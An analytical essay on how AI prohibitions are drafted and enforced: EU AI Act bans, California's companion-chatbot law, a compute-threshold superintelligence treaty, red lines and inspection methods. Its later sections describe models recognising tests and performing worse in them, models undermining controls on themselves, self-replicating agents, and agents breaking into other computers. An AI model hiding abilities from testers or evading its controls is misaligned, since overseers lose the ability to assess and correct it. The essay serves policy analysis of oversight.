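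"Untargeted" is about as vague as "easily" was in 1899. A company could take 50 million names from public registers, search for photographs of each person, and say that it had targeted all of them. Its database would be nearly as useful as one built by indiscriminate copying. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so a regulator might well reject this argument. The clause also covers only faces, so a company that collected recordings to identify people by their voices would have to comply with privacy law instead.

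The emotion recognition ban is a use restriction, like the rules that let police fire bullets that armies may not use. A shop may be able to run the software on its customers but not on its cashiers. The safety exception offers an obvious way round the ban. A haulage company could install cameras to detect drowsy drivers, then use the mood readings when deciding whom to promote. Using the readings for promotions would be illegal, but the equipment would look the same, so an inspector would have to find out what the managers did with the readings.

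The word "solely" in another Article 5 ban creates the same problem as "sole" in the 1899 gas declaration. The Act prohibits AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. A developer who adds one other kind of evidence, such as a past conviction, can argue that the ban no longer applies. The drafters included the word to allow software that helps police assess verifiable facts, but the text does not specify how much those facts must contribute to the prediction.

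All these bans cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it. They don't cover building one, because the Act exempts research and development before release, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The 1899 declaration banned only use, not manufacture or sale. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic analysis, divides the Article 5 bans into absolute and relative ones and describes the article's restrictive scope as limited.

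### The ban on AI-made sexual images of real people

Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made thousands of nude images of people, including children. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) describes the international outcry that followed. The EU added a ban on such images to Article 5 of the AI Act in an amending law of 8 July, and the ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

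The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers AI that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. A company that offers an AI system breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
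- The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, called it an "outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. That fairly describes the first case, but in the second, which covers general image generators, the ban depends on what the company has done to prevent the images.

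The second case mentions more kinds of design feature than any other clause discussed here, but it forbids none of them, so a company may use whatever architecture and training it likes. It isn't a capability ban either, since the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. The features are possible causes of a forbidden result, and a developer gains nothing by replacing one with another. This largely avoids Crozier's objection that designers would work around a list of forbidden details.

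The drafters had good reason not to ban the ability itself. A model that can draw people in swimwear or produce anatomical illustrations has learned most of what it needs to draw a nude. An image also doesn't show whether the person consented, so one of two identical images can be legal and the other illegal. The preamble lists clothing try-on apps and medical simulations among the uses that remain legal if they don't expose intimate parts or if the person has consented.

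The cost of this approach is that someone has to decide which safeguards are adequate. The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. It gives no figure. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, one in a thousand is an attempt to undress a real person, and the safeguards stop 99 per cent of those attempts:

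10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 100 images a day, or 36,500 a year.

A regulator could call that a 99 per cent reduction or 36,500 violations of people's dignity. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The guidelines may clarify the standard.

A developer who wanted to comply in form but keep the effect would probably start with the phrase "significant technical modification". It could publish a model's weights with refusal training that a user can undo with an afternoon of retraining. If that retraining counts as significant, the developer has complied. The preamble requires companies to anticipate people getting round the safeguards, but only without such a modification, so it doesn't settle whether the retraining is significant.

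The drafters did close some other loopholes. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, but a developer could not avoid it by placing a realistic body on the moon, because the test is whether the person looks real, whatever the background.

The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude picture of a classmate may therefore not breach this ban, although criminal law may well apply. The ban mainly affects companies, which seems sensible because one company can stop far more images than a court can by punishing users one at a time.

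The EU made this amendment quickly, whereas in 1907 the chairman at The Hague would not allow discussion of the bullet text. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of bans every year. The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), says that most of the member states consulted saw no need for changes yet. The report appeared on 20 May, and the EU adopted the new ban seven weeks later. One state had suggested banning AI intended to develop malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover that risk but said it would keep monitoring it.

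### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines them as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

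The law leaves the human-like features themselves legal. Its main duties fall on the operators of chatbot platforms:

- They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human.
- They may not let it talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
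- If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, display a reminder to take a break.
- For the same users, they must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct.

These rules are easy to check, and operators can satisfy them fairly easily without changing much about the product. A chatbot could tell a lonely 15-year-old that it missed her and beg her not to log off, as long as a notice appeared every three hours. If she talked for two and a half hours, closed the app and came back after dinner, the operator might treat this as a new conversation and restart the three-hour count. An operator that never asked users their age would also know of fewer minors, so it would have to show the notice to fewer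 of them.

The last duty is the part of SB 243 most like the 1899 text, because it specifies the form of the harmful content. It covers "visual material", so an explicit written story would be allowed unless it directly told the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct, and hinting would not count. A follow-up bill analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would require operators to prevent such material, not just take reasonable measures to do so. It would also cover chatbots that facilitate the exchange of explicit material.

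The suicide provision has a different weakness. It requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol but sets no minimum for how well the protocol must work. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. That number is hard to interpret, since a rise could mean that the chatbot was detecting distress more often or that it was causing more distress.

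New York passed similar transparency and safety provisions earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. California's psychiatrists' association supported an earlier version of the state's SB 243, while industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it.

China's internet regulator went further in its draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025. The draft included a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It would also bar providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent. This ban addresses the harm much more directly than a notice does, but it depends on the provider's intent. A company could train a chatbot for "user satisfaction", measured by the length of conversations, and make people dependent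 without ever writing that down as an aim. As with flattery, a ban on the training method (here, rewarding longer conversations) would be easier to check but might not remove the behaviour.

### A count of prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

These examples might be unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider count. It covers jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya. Five researchers searched official texts in June and July 2026 and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

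Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers found, 90 (71 per cent) forbade a use, 24 (19 per cent) a capability and 13 (10 per cent) an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on use were in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions came from the United Arab Emirates, where non-binding ethics principles state, for example, that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people.

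The study's classification has no category for design, so a ban on a way of building a system has to go under use, capability or outcome, and the study can't show how rare such bans are. Its examples suggest that a few exist. The Australian state of New South Wales tries to limit the risk of AI escaping human control partly by specifying features, such as a real-time kill switch and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines address the same risk by requiring human approval for critical actions.

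The figures on detection are more worrying. According to Schwab and colleagues, 56 per cent of the prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach. Most of the others leave monitoring to the company or agency that the rule binds, or don't name anyone. Only 14 per cent of those others, or about 8 of the 127 prohibitions (127 × 0.44 × 0.14), name an outside monitor. Absolute bans do worse than conditional ones, with 27 of 39 specifying no way to detect a breach. The 1899 declaration didn't name a monitor either, but the enemy could examine captured cartridges and had a strong reason to complain.

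The study leaves out the United States and China, and therefore the chatbot rules above, as well as everything to do with defence. It covers a deliberately chosen set of jurisdictions, so its percentages don't describe the world as a whole. It also counts sections of text, so a line in an ethics charter has the same weight as an EU ban with large fines. Still, the gap of 90 to 24 is wide enough that modest changes to the sample probably wouldn't reverse it.

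Schwab and colleagues argue that authorities can test for a capability before release but can enforce a ban on use only after misconduct or harm. This is broadly right, but misconduct can come well before harm. A regulator that finds an illegal face database has evidence of misconduct even if no one has yet used it to identify a person. To enforce the manipulation ban, a regulator would have to show at least that significant harm was likely.

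### Enforcement so far

There appear to have been no fines, recalls or court rulings under Article 5 or SB 243 by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that companies have complied, because the EU had hardly begun to enforce its bans. They applied from February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them started only on 2 August 2026. In its May review, the Commission reported that member states were still appointing authorities and had no practical experience. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only eight of the 27 member states had a contact point on the official list that March. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban on sexual images.

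These gaps matter most for small apps, because the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms and most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can demand information, inspect premises and open investigations, so it can act against a large company without waiting for Belgium.

The penalties also favour small companies. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a prohibited practice as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, with the lower figure applying to smaller businesses. A platform with a turnover of €3 billion could be fined €210 million. The maker of a nudification app with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a business expense. An order to withdraw the app would hurt the maker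 more, unless it could publish the app again under another name.

SB 243 relies on injured users to sue. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If an operator failed to show one reminder to each of 10,000 teenagers, the minimum damages would be $10 million, but each teenager would have to prove that the missing reminder caused an injury, which may be hard.

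Regulators have taken more action against the same features under older laws. Several European data protection authorities fined the American company Clearview AI for building a database of scraped faces before the AI Act's ban applied. The Commission also opened a formal investigation related to generative AI under other EU digital laws in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

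The clearest product redesign also came before the relevant ban. The Brussels Times reported that X had to block Grok from undressing real people after global outrage, months before the EU adopted its amendment. X could evidently remove most of the feature and keep the image generator, which made it easier for lawmakers to demand the same of everyone else.

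## Bans on whole AI capabilities, and how compliance with either kind could be checked

A capability ban would avoid Crozier's main objection to the 1899 text, because a developer who achieved the forbidden capability by a new method would still break the rule. But it is difficult to decide whether a system has the capability, and that decision should preferably come before anyone builds the system.

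### A proposed treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, is the most ambitious proposal. It aims to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the halt, which could last for decades. People could keep using existing models.

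Nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, so the agreement would limit something inspectors can count, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and has to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

The upper limit is below the amount of computation some developers already use for training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they chose a low limit because one set too high could be disastrous.

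The aim is to ban a capability, but the limit applies to how a developer makes the model. The St Petersburg Declaration's 400-gramme limit was a similar proxy.

The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them do 1.6 × 10¹⁶, and the time they need to reach each threshold is:

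- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week.
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years.

Somebody with a legal, unwatched cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold within days, but would need great patience to cross the upper one.

Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the scheme. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would reach the ability that takes 10²⁴ today (3⁴·² ≈ 100), and nobody would need permission for it. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer design alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

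For this reason the agreement would restrict research as well as training. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. The proposal relies on only thousands or tens of thousands of people having the necessary skills. Inspectors would also confirm that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, perhaps from a list. Such a list is also a design rule, but it is much stricter than the 1899 ban because developers could use only the methods on it. Crozier's imagined officers could use anything the text didn't mention.

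The drawbacks are serious, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of them. The world would give up useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### Red lines and the trouble with exact thresholds

A broader campaign began at the United Nations in September 2025 with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, managed by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. It asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but does not endorse any particular ones.

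Its examples mix several kinds of rule. Forbidding AI to control nuclear launches is a use restriction. Forbidding the development of AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation is closer to a capability ban, but that capability is hard to define. An ordinary coding agent can already copy files and rent a server, so if it had access to its own weights, it would have most of what it needs to replicate.

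By late 2026 governments had not agreed on a common list. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for one in September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking for common baselines and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

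The campaign's organisers, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, have meanwhile focused on the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit it until it can be done safely. The statement objects that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and calls for a common threshold that is independently verified. The same week, more than 27 heads of state and government called for AI to remain under human control, a general aim that is easier to agree on than a threshold.

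AI researchers disagree about whether a threshold would work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group disagreed about red lines.

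The interviewees' main worry was how precisely to define a ban. A forecasting researcher in the group said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Suppose a law banned any model that scored above 80 per cent on a set of AI research tasks. A model that was brilliant at choosing which experiment to run but clumsy at routine programming might score only 75. It would be legal, yet it might speed up AI research more than a banned model. A law against "autonomous self-improvement" would cover both models, but nobody could say exactly what else it covered. One interviewee pointed out that it might even cover the routine software that makes programs run faster.

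This argument is widely shared, but none of the interviewees had tried out a red line to measure how far it drifted, and Field and colleagues invited a non-random sample of 182 people. The reasoning is still sound, and the problem is much the same as choosing between a rule and a standard.

Interviewees also worried that a red line set too early might block harmless work and one set too late would be useless. A researcher at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Almost all of the 25 interviewees favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its own research. Another interviewee, who had left a leading company, was more favourable to red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

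### How the chemical weapons treaty defines its ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a "general-purpose criterion" that might avoid both a narrow list and a vague standard. It treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

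Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a water company may keep 50 tonnes of chlorine to disinfect a city's supply, but an army that fills shells with it has made chemical weapons, even though chlorine is on none of the convention's lists. The lists set out which chemicals need routine declarations and inspections, but they do not limit the ban. Novichok nerve agents were not on the lists when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The attack was still illegal, and governments added the Novichoks to the lists the following year.

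The 1899 gas declaration allowed a shell that had any purpose besides spreading gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a toxic chemical only if it is held for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks, for example, needs a few grams of nerve agent. If inspectors found three tonnes there, they could identify a violation without having to establish what the director intended.

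An AI version might forbid any system that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, unless its owner keeps it for permitted purposes and its scale and access suit those purposes. Under this rule, a company could let 40 verified security teams run the model on their own code, but could not offer it to anonymous customers with unrestricted internet access. The rule would cover designs not yet invented, and regulators could keep a separate list of known risky systems to decide where to send inspectors.

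The test of quantity works less well for software. Somebody has to manufacture each tonne of nerve agent, but a developer with one legitimate copy of a model can make a thousand more the same day. Regulators would instead have to count the chips that run the model or the accounts with access to it. That is possible while the model stays on a few companies' servers, but not after anyone can download it.

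A purpose test also depends on somebody intending the harm. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, suggest that the design of AI tools may soon shape world order as much as their users' choices do. The OpenAI agents that broke into other computers in 2026 belonged to a company with a legal purpose. The general-purpose criterion therefore works much better against deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons research, than against AI that escapes its owner's control.

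Even for chemical weapons, a good definition has not been enough to prevent their use. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* credits the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate with overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on Syrian towns, which was plainly illegal under the convention's definition.

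### What an inspector could examine

Unlike a captured cartridge, an AI feature may exist only in code, records or weights on one company's computers, so inspectors would need that company's cooperation or the legal power to enter its premises.

Inspectors under older arms treaties had ways to check hidden features. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement that can reveal harmful outcomes before they happen. This seems right about a model's abilities, but inspectors could check some other features reasonably well.

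**A ban on an architecture** is the easiest to check. An inspector could read the code that defines the network and the software that runs it. To confirm that the company uses this model, the inspector could take a digital fingerprint of the weights (a short string that changes if any weight does) and regenerate a random sample of the company's recorded outputs. If the code has no forbidden loop and the outputs match, the inspector can be fairly confident that this model has no such loop.

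The company could still have another model elsewhere. Inspectors could look for one by accounting for how the company's chips are used, but the accounts would have to be very exact. If the chips can perform 10²⁷ operations in a year and inspectors can account for 97 per cent of them, the other 3 per cent is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for 30 training runs at the proposed treaty's upper limit.

**A training method** leaves traces in software, logs and the copies of the model that developers save along the way. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and see whether the declared data and rewards turn the first into the second. Suppose a run has 1,000 such stretches and the company used a forbidden reward in 5 per cent of them. The chance of catching at least one is:

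- With 20 stretches chosen at random, 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.
- With 60 stretches, 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

Repeating 60 stretches would take 6 per cent of the original computing, which is expensive for a large model. The results would also never match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Inspectors would have to allow a margin of error, and a company might hide small changes within it.

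An ability is hardest to check because a model may have it and still fail a test. The testers may have prompted the model badly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. But if a model breaks into a well-defended test network even once, it has the ability.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a failed test is worth. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a banned ability, and that their tests would reveal the ability 80 per cent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is:

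(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8 per cent.

If the model can often recognise a test and does worse in it, the tests might reveal the ability only 30 per cent of the time. The same clean result would then leave a 23 per cent chance that the model has the ability, not much lower than the inspectors' starting estimate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the reasons outsiders cannot rely on examining a finished model.

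Some abilities also can't be tested against known answers. If a model fails to find a weakness in a cipher, the model may be incapable or the cipher may be sound. Before Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptographic systems in 2026, a regulator could not have written a test that required a model to find those weaknesses.

More experience may not settle these questions soon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model the risks of advanced AI. The methods engineers use for reactors and aircraft rely on a list of most of the ways a system might fail, and no such list exists for a general-purpose AI system.

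### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Late in 2026 two companies began to let outsiders examine more than the finished model. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had started work. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators would see the material and publish their reasoning about the risks.

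The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove sensitive details.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

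The access still produced something that the public could not have learned otherwise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models concerned was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

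This is a good example of what the interviewed researchers feared. The threshold was a number, and the company had better data on its own work than anyone else, but it still could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold. If crossing it had been illegal, a legal dispute over the difference between 1.97 and 2 could have lasted years.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

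Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but agreed that the arrangement fell short of the promise. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least say if OpenAI denies it access to something important.

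Inspecting a developer's internal work matters most for problems that arise before release. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A rule that applied only at a model's release would not have covered it either.

The harshest criticism came before METR's access began. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR had too few staff, was socially too close to the company and had no authority that Anthropic could not take away. An accountant with similar personal ties to a client might have to give up the audit. METR's willingness to question Anthropic's threshold suggests that it is more independent than Gyges feared. The point about authority is stronger, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily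 and could end it.

Such an arrangement would be even harder under a treaty between rival governments. China would be unlikely to trust an American non-profit's finding that an American company had obeyed a ban, particularly with most of the best evidence redacted. Each side would probably want its own inspectors, but they would see the secrets that the redactions protect.

### Comparing the two kinds of ban

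| | Design-specific ban | Capability ban |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | High if the feature has a name or a number | Easy to state, disputed near the limit |
| Cost | Low if a good alternative exists | High if useful work needs the same ability |
| Substitution | Another design with the same effect | Several permitted systems working together |
| Checking | Reading code, records and weights | Testing, which shows presence better than absence |
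| Obsolescence | Fast when designs change | Slow for the definition, fast for the tests |

How much usefulness a capability ban sacrifices depends largely on the ability banned. A general chatbot can lose its knowledge of virology with less harm to its usefulness than if it lost the skill of finding software flaws. The proposed superintelligence treaty is the extreme case, because its limit on training would stop developers from building large general models for any purpose. A ban on one architecture would leave them free to build equally large models in another way.

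Capability bans still leave some room for substitution. Suppose a law forbids any model that can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. A company could train one model to find flaws, another to write the code that exploits them and a third to choose targets. No single model would be illegal, but together they could carry out the whole attack. Lawmakers could extend the ban to any combination of systems, but they would then face the same problem as the diplomats who tried to define an autonomous weapon spread over a network.

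Checking a system's design gives more conclusive results than testing for a capability, but it reveals more confidential information. An inspector who reads the training code learns how the company builds its models, which is what a competitor would most like to know. A tester can look for a banned capability through the same interface that customers use and learn very little about the design. Companies and governments that care about secrecy might therefore prefer capability tests, even though passing one is weaker evidence of compliance.

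Capability bans should usually last longer than bans on design features, because people will still want to prevent AI from helping to make nerve agents after today's architectures are obsolete. The methods of applying a capability ban do become outdated, however. A test becomes less useful as models learn to recognise it or as everyone's model passes, and the limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow models to become more dangerous each year unless the research ban worked.

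The INF Treaty shows that states can dispute compliance even when a banned capability can be measured well. The treaty's lower range limit stayed at 500 kilometres throughout, but in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile beyond that range. Russia later said the missile, the 9M729, could fly only 480 kilometres. No inspector examined it, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The treaty ended in 2019.
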